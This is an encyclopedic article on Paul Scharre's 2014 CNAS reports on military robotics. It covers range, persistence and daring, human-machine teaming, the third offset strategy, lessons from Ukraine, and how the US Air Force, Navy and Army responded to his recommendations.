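# Paul Scharre's "Robotics on the Battlefield" reports and uninhabited systems in warfare

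## The two reports and the military problem they addressed

*Robotics on the Battlefield* (2014) is a two-part study of military robots by Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Part I, "Range, Persistence and Daring", came out on 21 May and covers what a single vehicle can do when it doesn't have to carry people. Part II, "The Coming Swarm", followed on 15 October and covers groups of robots that cooperate. Both parts make recommendations, and both were motivated by concern about missiles. Other countries and some armed groups were acquiring the precise weapons that had let US forces operate almost unopposed since the Cold War. Scharre thought robots could let US forces keep operating within range of those weapons.

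### Scharre and the 20YY initiative

Scharre served as an Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan, where, as Roth (2017) recounts in *Robotics revolutionary*, he first saw how robots could reduce troop casualties from roadside bombs. From 2008 to 2013 he worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where he headed the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. He told Roth that he had watched an "accidental robotics revolution" in those years. Commanders kept asking for more surveillance aircraft, and by his account the Air Force went from about a dozen round-the-clock Predator and Reaper patrols to more than sixty only because Defense Secretary Robert Gates forced it to.

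At CNAS, Scharre directed the 20YY Warfare Initiative, a multiyear effort to work out how emerging technologies might change war. The initiative opened on 22 January 2014 with *20YY*, a report by CNAS's chief executive, Robert Work, and its director of studies, Shawn Brimley (CNAS 2014). They thank Scharre for his "valuable insights" (Work and Brimley 2014). The title leaves the year blank to avoid an argument about when robots would come to dominate combat. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which makes long-range comparisons of US and foreign forces, had used the same device in Future Warfare 20XX, a series of war games that ran from 1995 to 2000.

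### Precise weapons in other hands

Work and Brimley base their argument on the accuracy of weapons. Unguided shells and bombs usually miss, and by a wider margin the farther they travel, so armies used to gather hundreds of guns or aircraft to be sure of destroying a target. A guided weapon corrects its path in flight, so it is about as accurate at its longest range as at its shortest. With guided weapons and a "battle network" of sensors to find targets and command posts to assign them, a small, scattered force can destroy a much larger one from far away. It needs to fire only enough weapons to overwhelm the enemy's defences, since it no longer has to make up for inaccuracy.

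The United States built such networks first and on the largest scale. Guided weapons made up less than 10 per cent of the munitions its forces used in the Gulf War of 1991 and nearly 65 per cent in the invasion of Iraq in 2003. This advantage depended on opponents lacking comparable capabilities, which several had acquired by 2014. Work and Brimley wrote that Chinese ballistic missiles could already reach US bases throughout East Asia and aircraft carriers well out into the western Pacific, and they expected Guam to come within range soon. Iran was passing guided weapons to Hezbollah, which had used such weapons against Israeli forces in Lebanon in 2006. Even an armed group without state support could pack a small commercial drone with explosives. In War on the Rocks in January 2014, Scharre and Brimley warned that one terrorist could field a swarm of aircraft bought off the shelf.

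Scharre opens Part I with what defence planners call anti-access weapons, such as long-range missiles and air defences, which keep an opponent's forces out of a region or make operating there very dangerous. He argues that US conventional superiority is eroding and that, if nothing changes, US forces will have less freedom to move and will fight in places where both states and armed groups can strike targets accurately.

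This problem is especially serious for the United States, partly because of geography. In *Interview with Greg Grant* (Manea, 2025), Grant, who later served under Work at the Pentagon, explains that in a war over Taiwan, China would fight beside its own mainland, while US forces would have to cross the Pacific and crowd onto a limited number of airfields and ports. The US military also delivers most of its firepower from aircraft, so missiles that crater the airfields and drive off the carriers would take away its main means of striking back and leave its troops and surface ships exposed. Grant adds that satellites are at risk. They belong to the network that finds targets and guides weapons, so an opponent who disabled them could weaken the whole network without shooting down any aircraft.

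Better defences would not solve the problem either, if the 20XX games were right. Players and observers came away convinced that guided weapons favour the attacker. Years later, in *Readying the U.S. Military for Future Warfare*, Scharre (2018) told a House committee about a simulation in which a Chinese missile strike on US bases in the region could destroy more than 200 aircraft on the ground. The simulation, run by his CNAS colleagues, illustrates the fear but does not measure the danger. Work and Brimley thought nuclear weapons made direct war with an advanced state unlikely. They expected most future conflicts to be irregular ones in which small arms would kill more people than guided missiles, but they argued that US interventions of every kind would cost more.

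Rising costs made the problem worse. Compensation per active-duty service member grew by 57 per cent between fiscal years 2001 and 2012. Work and Brimley calculated that even if that growth slowed to its historical rate, personnel could take up 46 per cent of the defence budget by 2021. Crewed aircraft and ships were also becoming more expensive because they needed stealth, longer range or elaborate defences to survive guided weapons. The likely result was a smaller force facing more missiles. Work and Brimley expected mass, meaning large numbers of weapons or vehicles brought to a fight, to matter again as guided weapons spread. They looked to uncrewed machines to provide it because people and crewed vehicles cost too much.

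### Uninhabited, remotely piloted, autonomous

Most writers at the time, including Work and Brimley, used the word "unmanned". Scharre prefers "uninhabited" because people are still involved, though not on board. His *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare* (2015) opens by advising readers against "unmanned aircraft" and especially against "drones". An uninhabited vehicle is any vehicle with no person on board, however it is steered. Scharre gave the Packbot, a ground robot, as one example in an article that CNAS excerpted in October 2014.

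A remotely piloted vehicle is one that a person elsewhere flies or drives continuously over a communications link. A familiar example is the Predator, which the Air Force calls a "remotely piloted aircraft." Such a vehicle may steady itself or follow a set route without help, but according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare*, it cannot decide for itself where to go or what to attack.

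Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without continuous human control. Scharre's example in *How to Lose the Robotics Revolution* (2014) is the X-47B, an experimental jet that the Navy had been testing aboard an aircraft carrier. A machine can have more autonomy in some tasks than in others. An aircraft could take off, navigate and land by itself but still wait for a person's order before firing. Pentagon guidelines in 2014 called for a human in the loop for offensive lethal force.

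Whether a vehicle has autonomy is also separate from whether it has a crew. *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, an article in War on the Rocks, gives the example of some crewed military aircraft, which have a system that takes over the controls if a disoriented pilot is about to fly into the ground. The article uses "robot" only for an uninhabited system with at least some autonomy, generally including a crude ability to sense its surroundings and react. By that standard, a vehicle that a person steers at every moment is not a robot, though people call it one in ordinary speech and often in the debate over Scharre's reports.

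The vocabulary matters because the existing machines did not suit the problem. In 2014 the US had thousands of uninhabited vehicles, mostly remotely piloted, and many were designed for uncontested airspace. An opponent with modern electronic weapons would attack the link between vehicle and operator. Scharre's slides for *Ground Robotics* note that a vehicle with no person on board depends on either that link or onboard automation. It also lacks a human brain, which he rates above any computer. His answer was human-machine teaming, in which machines do what can be automated and people make the decisions that require judgment.

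### How the work is divided, and its thesis

Part I covers individual vehicles. With no crew to tire or lose, a vehicle can go farther, stay longer and take risks that no commander would ask of people. These advantages matter if missiles push bases and carriers back, because vehicles must then travel farther to reach the fight and may be lost there. In Part II, Scharre turns to vehicles that coordinate with one another. He claims they offer greater mass, intelligence, coordination and speed, which could help make up for the shrinking size of the force.

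In Part I, Scharre writes that the winner of the robotics revolution will be whoever "figures out how best to use it," not whoever has the technology first or even has the best of it. He makes the same argument about swarms in Part II, reasoning that much of the technology behind them will be widely available, so owning it gives no lasting lead. Rivals cannot buy the doctrine, training and command arrangements needed to use it well.

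In Part I, Scharre compares the robots of 2014 to the tank and the aircraft at the end of the First World War. Both had seen combat by 1918, but only in niche roles, and they became truly important later. In testimony to a Senate committee the next year, Scharre (2015) explained that tanks or aircraft alone might be useful, but the German blitzkrieg also required new training, new organisations and new ideas about how to use them. He saw a warning in this for the United States, because a dominant power has invested in the existing way of fighting and grown used to it, while weaker powers have to innovate.

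The comparison illustrates well the claim that use matters more than invention. It is weaker as a forecast because it starts from two weapons already known to have succeeded. Many other devices filled a niche in one war and still filled only a niche in the next, and in 1918 it would have been hard to tell which weapons would become more important. Scharre's case for robots therefore has to rest on the particular advantages he claims for them. He was more worried that the Pentagon's bureaucracy would keep the United States from finding out how useful robots could be.

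### The third offset strategy

Work, who co-wrote the 20YY report, got the chance to act on it soon after it appeared, when he became deputy secretary of defense in mid-2014. He held the post until mid-2017. By August 2014 he was calling publicly for a "third offset strategy". CNAS's *Can America Maintain Its Military-Technology Edge?* (2014) explains that by "offset" he meant a way for one force to overcome or reduce another's advantages. In the early 1950s the United States had relied on nuclear weapons to make up for the Soviet bloc's larger armies. From the mid-1970s it relied on precision weapons and stealth for much the same purpose. Work wanted the third offset to counter the missiles and air defences of China and Russia.

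*A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021) reports that Work most often named artificial intelligence, machine learning and autonomous vehicles, though at times he seemed open to any technology that brought new ways of fighting. He also wanted closer ties with Silicon Valley, and he wanted the department to treat China and Russia as competitors, which was not yet official thinking. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the effort that November as part of a Defense Innovation Initiative, but NDU Press (2018) names Work as the originator of the idea. Gentile and colleagues judge it a success because the 2018 National Defense Strategy adopted many of its tenets and because it helped the department and Silicon Valley work together. They thought it was too early to say whether it had offset anything. They also point out that nobody knows how well the earlier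 offsets would have worked, since the Soviet invasion they were meant to defeat never came.

The documented links to the Third Offset Strategy are mostly with the January report by Work and Brimley rather than with Scharre's reports, although Part I appeared at about the time Work took office and Part II a month before Hagel's announcement. Brimley (2014) cited the January report when he testified on *The Third Offset Strategy* before a House committee that December. According to MITRE's *Third Offset Strategy*, the target areas of the Pentagon's new long-range research programme included robotics and autonomy, miniaturisation, big data and advanced manufacturing. Work and Brimley had named all of these in their report. Because Work was running the strategy, it is at least plausible that the report shaped it.

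There is less evidence that Scharre's own two reports influenced policy. *The Landpower Robot Revolution Is Coming*, published by the Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute, quotes him on how uninhabited systems could bring mass back to the fight. This shows that Army analysts read him, but not that he affected policy. In *Swarming the Battlefield*, a January 2015 CNAS article, Scharre draws on the Pentagon rather than the other way around, noting that its leaders had called robotics a critical part of their research plan.

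Grant traces the strategy further back. He told Manea that much of the thinking came out of Net Assessment's war games, and that before taking office Work had sought out William Perry and Paul Kaminski, veterans of the 1970s offset, to ask how they had done it. Grant said that facing China so far from home, the American edge was "never going to be numbers", so it had to be better technology. By contrast, Scharre argued in Part II, "The Coming Swarm", that cheap enough robots could give the United States an edge in numbers.

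## What changes when no one is on board

A crew tires, takes up weight and space, and has to come home. Greater range, persistence and daring each come from removing one or more of these limits. These advantages overlap, since an aircraft that can stay up longer can usually go farther too.

### Range

Pilot fatigue often limits how long a fighter can fly, since tankers can refuel it in the air. In his 2018 testimony, Scharre estimated that an uninhabited aircraft with refuelling could stay up for 10 to 20 hours or more, far longer than a pilot can manage in a single-seat aircraft. That would allow deep strikes from bases and carriers outside the reach of anti-access weapons. He wanted stealthy uninhabited aircraft to support the new B-21 bomber by staying inside enemy territory to hunt mobile missile launchers and radars. Such targets may move before a missile fired from far away reaches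 them.

Taking out the cockpit can also make a vehicle smaller, stealthier and more agile. Scharre notes in his ground robotics slides that this gain shrinks as vehicles get larger, probably because a person and a seat would weigh more than an entire small drone but add very little to a bomber. A bomber also has room for a second pilot, so one can rest while the other flies.

Scharre's best worked example is in *Yes, Unmanned Combat Aircraft are the Future*, a 2015 article for War on the Rocks. It draws on a 2009 study by the research organisation RAND, which found that Chinese missiles could wreck the US bases nearest Taiwan and decide the air war almost before it began. US fighters would then have to fly from Guam or nearby islands. The round trip takes more than seven hours, or 90 per cent of the eight-hour flight he sets as a pilot's limit. By his figures, keeping 16 crewed fighters over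 Taiwan around the clock would take more than 500 aircraft. Fewer than 70 uninhabited fighters could do the same if each could fly for 16 hours with refuelling. He estimated that this would save over $50 billion if each aircraft cost as much as an F-35. In a talk that year, reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Future of Autonomy Isn't Autonomous*, he put the saving at $53 billion in procurement and $2 billion in operations.

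A simple reconstruction, not Scharre's own calculation, shows where the difference comes from. If an aircraft can fly for E hours and needs T hours to travel each way, it spends E − 2T hours of each flight on station. Keeping N aircraft there therefore requires N × E/(E − 2T) in the air at any moment. Here N is 16 and the round trip, 2T, takes 7.2 hours. An eight-hour flight leaves only 48 minutes over Taiwan, so 160 aircraft must be airborne. A 16-hour flight leaves 8.8 hours, eleven times as long, so about 29 are enough.

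| Transit each way | Airborne with 8 hours' endurance | Airborne with 16 hours' endurance |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 hours | 160 | 29 |
| 3 hours | 64 | 26 |
| 1 hour | 21 | 18 |

Scharre's published fleets are larger because they must also include aircraft on the ground for repair or between flights. His totals imply a fleet of about three crewed aircraft for each one in the air, but only about 2.4 for uninhabited aircraft. The lower ratio is plausible because longer flights mean fewer turnarounds, but it widens the gap between the two fleet sizes beyond what endurance alone explains.

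The result depends heavily on distance. If the trip takes three hours, the crewed requirement falls by more than half, and at one hour the advantage of uninhabited fighters nearly disappears. The calculation therefore strongly supports using them in the Pacific once the nearer bases are gone, but barely supports using them where there is a usable airfield close to the fighting.

It also assumes that the tankers survive. Breaking Defense (2024) reported on a study in which Chinese strikes on air bases crippled US and allied forces for 12 days, while the loss of runways for tankers affected operations for more than a month. Scharre calculated that his uninhabited fleet would need over 75 per cent less aerial refuelling, but a fighter's 16 hours would still depend on tankers having usable runways.

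### Persistence

The same freedom from fatigue lets a vehicle stay in one place to watch or relay signals. Zenko, in *The Coming Future of Autonomous Drones*, says drones of the Predator's general type can stay airborne for 14 to 40 hours, depending on what they carry. Scharre cites an uninhabited flight of 80 hours. He also cites a refuelled flight of 64 days in 1958, but this is odd evidence for his case because the aircraft was a Cessna 172 with two men aboard. It shows how long a machine can keep flying, but also that two people taking turns can endure a very long flight when they are not under fire.

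Scharre considered communication the most valuable use. If an opponent disabled satellites, uninhabited aircraft that stayed up for days could relay messages and navigation signals between the forces below. Scharre and Brimley also imagined uninhabited scouts that would stay on land, at sea or under water for weeks or months.

The longer an aircraft stays over an area, the more time the enemy has to respond. An analysis from the Hoover Institution says the Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, can fly for up to 27 hours and costs around $30 million, half the price of a fighter. It served well against armed groups with few air defences, but even basic defences threaten it, especially when combined with jamming of its control link. Its endurance is therefore less useful over a defended country, where it can be shot down.

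### Daring

Daring means that a commander can order a mission that will probably destroy the vehicle, because nobody is aboard. In *Robots at War and the Quality of Quantity* (2015), Scharre points to thousands of old Army vehicles, including Humvees and M113 personnel carriers, that lack the armour to protect people in future wars. He estimates that kits costing tens of thousands of dollars apiece could turn them into robots. The robots could lead an advance and draw fire, make a false attack, or land by parachute behind enemy lines to find targets, with no plan for bringing them back.

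The idea was older than the technology Scharre had in mind. In the 1960s and 1970s, the Air Force flew thousands of reconnaissance missions over Vietnam, China and North Korea with uninhabited aircraft called Fireflies. They followed a preset route, and a helicopter caught them in the air at the end of their flights.

Scharre says that the freedom to take risks with an uninhabited aircraft depends on the mission and the aircraft's cost. A commander who sends a $30 million Reaper on a one-way mission saves a crew's lives but may not have another Reaper. Crews don't always refuse such missions, either. Pietrucha (2015), in *Why the Next Fighter Will Be Manned, and the One After That*, writes that in more than 150 combat missions he never saw an American crew turn back because the risk had exceeded the agreed limit.

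### The brain left behind

Ray Mabus, the Navy secretary, had said that the F-35 would almost certainly be the last crewed strike fighter his department bought. Mike Pietrucha, an Air Force colonel who had flown in the back seat of fighters, answered him. General Mark Welsh, the Air Force chief of staff, disagreed with Mabus, according to Scientific American in *Future "Top Guns" Will Be Battle Managers Flying Bigger, Slower Aircraft*. Aboulafia (2015) also disagreed in *The End Of History And The Last Manned Fighter?* and expected the Navy's next fighter to have a pilot.

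Pietrucha argues that an aircrew does three jobs and that machines could barely do the easiest one, flying. In October 2012, a Predator in Afghanistan developed a propeller fault. Its remote pilot, following a faulty checklist, moved the propeller to an angle that produced reverse thrust. The propeller jammed there, and he had to crash the aircraft into empty ground. Pietrucha argues that an autonomous aircraft would have had the same faulty checklist in its software.

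A crew on board can also change the plan during an attack. In February 1968 two F-4 Phantoms went to attack bombers at Phuc Yen airfield in North Vietnam. Ground fire tore off part of the lead aircraft's wing, stopped an engine and wounded one of the crew. The aircraft was too slow for its cluster bombs to work, so the crew dropped their weapons, racks and fuel tanks on top of the bombers and disabled two of them. Pietrucha doubts that any amount of programming would produce that attack.

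The hardest job is deciding what to hit. In April 1999 an F-15E crew launched a guided weapon at the supposed position of a Serbian radar. They saw a tower twelve seconds before impact, worked out that it belonged to a church, and steered the weapon into a field with three seconds left. Pietrucha says aircrew are routinely expected to make such judgments, but that it is unreasonable to expect them of a machine. He adds that crews pass on what they learn, and that an air force without fighter crews would soon lose a century of experience.

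Scharre agreed that machines would not match human judgment soon, but he argued that an uninhabited fighter needs only enough autonomy to do a useful task as part of a human-machine team. It does not have to do everything a crew does. He had compared such teams to "centaur" chess, in which a human and a program play as one side. People in crewed fighters would direct nearby uninhabited aircraft over short-range links that are hard to detect or jam. Computers would find possible targets and send back pictures, and a person would approve the attack.

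Still pictures matter because a jammed or hidden link cannot carry video. Scharre printed a still of vehicles in Iraq, about 12 kilobytes, in which a trained operator could tell a tank from a bus. A 15-kilobyte image was enough to show Pietrucha's church. He claimed that a 1990s modem, at 56 kilobits per second, could send two of the smaller frames every second, but this overstates the rate more than threefold. Fifty-six kilobits is seven kilobytes, so each frame would take about 1.7 seconds. In the nine seconds the F-15E crew had to decide, an operator would have seen about five pictures, not the 18 that Scharre's rate implies. Five might have been enough for a church, which doesn't move, but would be much less adequate for a moving target.

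The Serbian case also supports Scharre's proposal to keep a person close by with a good connection. The weapon was itself an uninhabited vehicle, and the officer who saved the church was steering it from the aircraft over a link, using a camera in the weapon's nose.

The two men agreed more than their titles suggest. Pietrucha thought uninhabited wingmen for crewed fighters were nearly within reach, and Scharre called a near future with no crewed aircraft "simply silly". In 2023 the Air Force announced plans for such wingmen, which it calls collaborative combat aircraft. In *No Dominant Strategy for Air Dominance*, Sharp warns that no single design can excel at all the missions the service has in mind for them.

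Pietrucha's doubts applied "absent technological breakthroughs" in machine sensing and learning, and Scharre expected machines to remain brittle unless methods such as neural networks made major advances. Neural networks have since made such advances. Progress in software has also weakened the chess analogy, because programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little. War is much less orderly than chess, so this doesn't show that people are dispensable in combat, but the division of work that Scharre drew in 2015 can't be taken as permanent.

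### What Ukraine adds

Russia's war in Ukraine has tested these ideas on a scale no one had seen by 2014, though mostly with smaller and cheaper machines than Scharre's fighters. Long-range drones have let Ukraine hit refineries and airfields deep inside Russia without risking pilots, much as Part I describes the advantage of range. Because Russia jams satellite navigation, some of these drones navigate by comparing camera images with stored images of the ground. But Mandle (2026) argues in *High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems* that conventional munitions still dominate Ukraine's long-range and precision fire.

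Persistence has taken a form that Part I did not emphasise, with many drones flying in turn rather than one staying up for a long time. A small quadcopter flies for less than an hour, but units send up one after another, so somebody is nearly always watching the front. Troops or vehicles that gather for an attack are likely to come under fire before they start, and both armies now move in small groups. Scharre had expected a contest between hiding and finding, and near the front the finders are ahead.

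The evidence is clearest for daring. The Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month (cited in Ferguson, 2025, *Ghost in the Machine*). No air force could lose crewed aircraft at anything like that rate. At sea, Ukraine had almost no warships left, but it used explosive drone boats for attacks that would have been suicide missions with a crew aboard. The boats sank several Russian ships and helped push most of the Black Sea Fleet out of Sevastopol to ports farther east.

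The share of losses that drones cause is harder to establish. Roman Kostenko, a senior Ukrainian member of parliament, told the New York Times in March 2025 that they caused about 70 per cent of casualties on both sides. He had an interest in the answer, but Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute had made a similar estimate for equipment that February, attributing 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian systems to small drones. Mandle, however, says that first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a camera, destroy only 10 to 15 per cent of vehicles, and that most of their strikes hit vehicles already stopped by mines or missiles. Different counting methods explain some of the gap. Watling and Reynolds include damaged systems and other kinds of small drone, and a tank that a mine stops and a drone burns can be attributed to either weapon.

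The war in Ukraine also shows the risk of relying on a communications link. Watling and Reynolds found that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets, partly because of jamming. Engineers on both sides have responded by building drones that lock on to a target the pilot has chosen and steer themselves through the last stretch, where the signal is often weakest. They have also built drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed but limits their range. The self-steering drones are close to Scharre's division of work, in which a person makes the choice. Scharre accepted that small still images were too coarse for tracking individual people, but thought this would matter little because he expected jamming mainly in wars where the targets were military equipment. The war in Ukraine has not fit that expectation, since drone pilots there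 hunt individual soldiers under some of the heaviest jamming ever used.

### Whether this is a revolution

Hinote and Ryan (2024), writing for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, cited the wars in Nagorno-Karabakh, Ukraine and Gaza to argue that uncrewed systems point to a transformation of military operations in every domain. Scharre now agrees that a transformation is under way. In *Losing the War of the Future* (2026), published in Foreign Affairs after the US campaign against Iran, he names drones and artificial intelligence as the technologies "now transforming warfare".

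Mandle, a fellow at the Army War College, denies it, arguing that drones have not changed strategic outcomes, are losing their edge as countermeasures improve, and still depend on human control. His article appeared in August 2026, but its evidence is older. It describes peace talks in 2025 as still to come, and its latest examples of countermeasures date from December 2024.

The first ground is the most serious, and Scharre had answered it years before. In *Future of Warfare*, his 2015 Senate testimony, he recalled that the machine gun gave Britain a decisive advantage in Africa against people who had none. By 1916 Germany had machine guns too, and 20,000 British soldiers died in one day on the Somme. The weapon had changed how armies could fight, but neither side won because of it. Mandle's observation that Russia built its own drone force and cancelled Ukraine's early lead fits this pattern.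 Mandle also leaves out the Black Sea, where drones affected more than a local battle.

Every successful weapon attracts countermeasures, and tanks still mattered after armies acquired anti-tank guns. Mandle's own examples, such as Ukraine's network of microphones on poles that detect incoming drones, show how much armies have had to change in response. Human control is an odd reason to deny that drones are revolutionary, since tanks and aircraft had crews. Mandle really means that full autonomy, especially in swarms, would be revolutionary. That is a forecast about a later technology, and it does little to show whether current drones have already changed war.

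Scharre argued that the blitzkrieg needed new organisations as well as tanks. By that test, Ukraine's creation of a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, looks like strong evidence of a similar change. Mandle instead sees it as a sign that the independent drone units of the early war were a temporary adaptation and that the military is returning to its ordinary structure. But armies do not usually set up a new branch for something they regard as temporary.

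The sceptics have a stronger case on the need for soldiers. Mandle notes that Ukraine can build some four million drones a year and is still desperately short of soldiers. Ferguson objects to Western governments cutting their forces in the belief that machines will fill the gap. The British Army, for example, has shrunk from 109,600 to 76,950 since 2000. He expects wars with more machines to be easier to start and harder to finish, and thinks large numbers of troops will still have to settle them. Scharre similarly warned in 2015 against the illusion of quick, easy wars. He also expected people to stay near the fighting to command the machines, so his case never required a smaller army, though a government that cannot find enough recruits has an obvious reason to interpret it as support for one.

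## What Part I told the US services to do, and what they did

Part I told each military service to build something or change a rule. The table follows the list in *Pockets of Resistance Threaten Robotics Funding*, which AFCEA, a professional association for military communications, published when the report came out.

| For | Recommendation | Reason | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | Multi-aircraft control, in which one operator directs several aircraft | More patrols from the same number of operators | Unfunded in 2014; the idea has returned with drones that fighter pilots will direct |
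| Air Force | High-altitude, long-endurance relay aircraft | Messages and navigation signals if an enemy disables satellites | No such fleet; the Air Force has long tried to retire its high-altitude Global Hawks |
| Air Force | Low-cost aircraft for attacking air defences | No crews at risk on very dangerous missions | Partly met: US forces now have cheap one-way attack drones, and larger aircraft are entering production |
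| Navy | A stealthy deep-strike carrier drone | Strikes from carriers that stay out of missile range | The Navy chose a tanker, the MQ-25, due in service in 2029 |
| Navy | Small uninhabited boats | A way to stop swarming attack boats before they reach warships | US forces in the Middle East received over 100 sea drones in 2026, for scouting and strike |
| Army | Flying Gray Eagles from the United States between deployments | More surveillance from existing crews and aircraft | The Army kept to forward deployment during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan |
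| Army | An end to the ban on uninhabited casualty evacuation, and vehicles for the job | Rescue of the wounded without risk to another crew | Unclear whether the Army has lifted the ban; Ukraine uses ground robots for the task |
| Marine Corps | A long-endurance aircraft flown from amphibious ships | Surveillance and close air support without a runway ashore | The Marines dropped plans for a ship-based aircraft and bought land-based Reapers |
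| Defense Secretary's office | A senior innovation group led by the deputy secretary | Money for technologies that threaten existing interests | Deputy secretaries have led such groups since 2014 |

Only the innovation group came about quickly and in roughly the form Scharre proposed. In November 2014 Hagel told Work to set up a panel on new capabilities. Work had been thinking along these lines for years, so Part I may have had little to do with it.

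### Gray Eagle and Predator

Scharre expected resistance. Two months after Part I, he argued that the Pentagon's own cultures and bureaucracies threatened the American lead in robots more than commercial competition or tight budgets did. The department had published many documents praising uninhabited systems but spent only 5% of its research, development and procurement money on them. That figure is weak evidence of prejudice, because nobody knows what the right share would have been, and if robots are cheap, a small share of the money can buy a large share of the vehicles.

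His comparison of the Army's Gray Eagle and the Air Force's Predator is much better evidence. The two aircraft look almost identical and use the same underlying technology. An Air Force officer in a flight suit flew the Predator with a joystick from a mock cockpit, while an enlisted soldier directed the Gray Eagle from a console and the aircraft took off and landed by itself. Air Force crews worked from bases in the United States, with a small team abroad for launch and recovery. The Army sent its operators to the war zone, so for each one deployed it needed about two more at home, waiting their turn.

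Scharre proposed that Army operators keep deploying but also fly missions remotely when at home. If half of those at home had done so, the number flying missions would have doubled, provided there were enough aircraft. An internal Army study confirmed in 2011 that remote operation was more efficient, but the Army didn't adopt it. Scharre thought this was because going to war is central to being a soldier.

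The Air Force accepted flying aircraft remotely from the United States but resisted having one person control several at once. Some in the service thought of such aircraft as "out of control". Early experiments had also gone badly, because the controls were awkward and operators had too much to do. In 2010 Gates ordered that nearly $50 million be spent on improving the technology. By Scharre's account, the Air Force did not comply, and its officials admitted informally that they saw multi-aircraft control as an investment for the "decade after next". Meanwhile, the Army was about to introduce a control station that would let one soldier handle two Gray Eagles.

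Each service had therefore accepted a change that the other rejected, with nearly the same machine, so technical obstacles can't explain the difference. Identity can explain it, since Air Force leaders define themselves by flying and Army leaders by deploying. Scharre cites psychological research on "identity-protective cognition", the tendency to ignore information that would set a person against a group they depend on. He also mentions sailors who resisted steam engines and cavalrymen who would not give up horses.

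Rivalry between the services can also block adoption or speed it up. Army leaders feared that if they ran the Gray Eagle the Air Force's way, the Air Force would end up with it. According to War Room, the Army War College's online journal, the Air Force has often made crucial investments only when it feared losing a mission to another service. Congress eventually made the Air Force use enlisted drone pilots, against the service's wishes.

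Multi-aircraft control would also have reduced staffing less than its name suggests. Defense One (2026) quotes an estimate by retired general David Petraeus and scholar Isaac Flanagan that one continuous Predator patrol needed nearly 150 people. They argue that trained people and organisation, rather than aircraft, limited the number of patrols. Only some of the 150 flew the aircraft, so having each pilot fly two aircraft would have left most of the staffing problem unsolved.

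### The carrier drone that became a tanker

In 2014 the Navy was planning a carrier-based drone for surveillance and strike but had not decided how stealthy or heavily armed it should be. Part I asked for a version that could penetrate defended airspace and attack targets far inland. In early 2016 the Pentagon changed the programme to one for a refuelling aircraft, which became Boeing's MQ-25 Stingray.

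Even the tanker has been delayed. Its planned entry into service has slipped from 2024 to 2026, then 2027 and now February 2029, according to Defense One's *Navy's drone refueler notches first flight* (2026). The first operational aircraft flew on 25 April 2026. In May the Navy approved low-rate production, with initial lots of three, three and five aircraft out of a planned 76, according to Lobeda's *Navy's MQ-25A Stingray secures Milestone C approval* (2026). Boeing's *MQ-25A Stingray completes second test flight* (2026) describes operators on the ground sending commands while the aircraft manages its own engine and flight controls. Naval aviation has evidently accepted a good deal of automation, at least in a tanker.

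Scharre (2026) says the Navy made this choice "to save pilots' jobs" and gave up reach and striking power. Room on a carrier's deck is limited, so each drone takes the place of a crewed fighter. He contrasts naval aviators with the submarine force, which has largely welcomed underwater robots because they complement submarines rather than replace them.

Deck space is limited and a tanker takes up room too, but the Navy says the MQ-25 makes up for this by relieving the fighters that currently refuel other aircraft. Lobeda writes that the new tanker will free more Super Hornets for strike missions and reduce wear on them. A strike drone would have had to outperform the fighter it displaced, which was much harder to promise in 2016.

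The tanker also had an advantage over a stealthy bomber in survivability and cost, because it can stay outside the enemy's defences and so needs less stealth. Defense One reports that supplier problems, design difficulties and poor quality still delayed it. A stealthy bomber would probably have had more trouble. The Navy wants $771 million for three MQ-25s in 2027, or $257 million each, though the request may cover more than the aircraft. Few commanders would treat a vehicle at that price as expendable.

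The Navy therefore had respectable reasons for its choice, and Scharre's essay offers no direct evidence that concern about jobs decided it. Still, he is right about what the Navy lost. A tanker gives a fighter more fuel but does nothing about its pilot's fatigue, which Part I presented as the most important limit to remove.

### Wingmen for fighter pilots

The Air Force has gone further. On 17 June 2026 it gave General Atomics and Anduril contracts to build at least 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft between them by the end of the decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts* (2026) reports a long-term goal of about 1,000 of these semi-autonomous wingmen. The service has asked for $996.5 million to begin buying them in 2027. It has not disclosed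 the value of the contracts or the number of aircraft in each lot, so the price per aircraft is still uncertain. DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026) quotes a claim that they have a significantly larger combat radius than current crewed fighters.

This programme is the largest step any service has taken towards the combat aircraft Scharre wanted, and it brings back multi-aircraft control in a form pilots can accept, with a pilot in charge. Scharre had proposed this arrangement in 2015, though a sceptic could say that the Air Force agreed to robots once they became assistants to its most prestigious group. The programme fits his account of culture, but also the simpler view that the Air Force adopted the idea when the technology was ready.

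### The Army's ban, and its helicopters

Scharre singled out casualty evacuation because the Army had forbidden the use of robots for it, which went further than giving them little money. The motive was understandable, since a wounded soldier alone in a robot has no medic and could be stranded if the link broke. But if reaching him is too dangerous for a crewed vehicle, the alternative to a robot may be to leave him where he is. Ukrainian units have faced that choice often enough to send ground robots for their wounded, though the trips are slow and the robots sometimes fail or come under attack on the way.

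Military culture can also, less obviously, reward units for persisting with ageing equipment. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) gives an example from Army aviation, where Steckler served as an officer. In Iraq in 2006, a task force paired Apache attack helicopters with drones, and its commander said this raised mission success from 80 per cent to as much as 95. From 2014 to 2025, the Army tried to make the pairing permanent with the Shadow, an ageing surveillance drone, but some units left their Shadows at home when they deployed. Steckler's squadron won an award as the Army's top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its persistence with the project.

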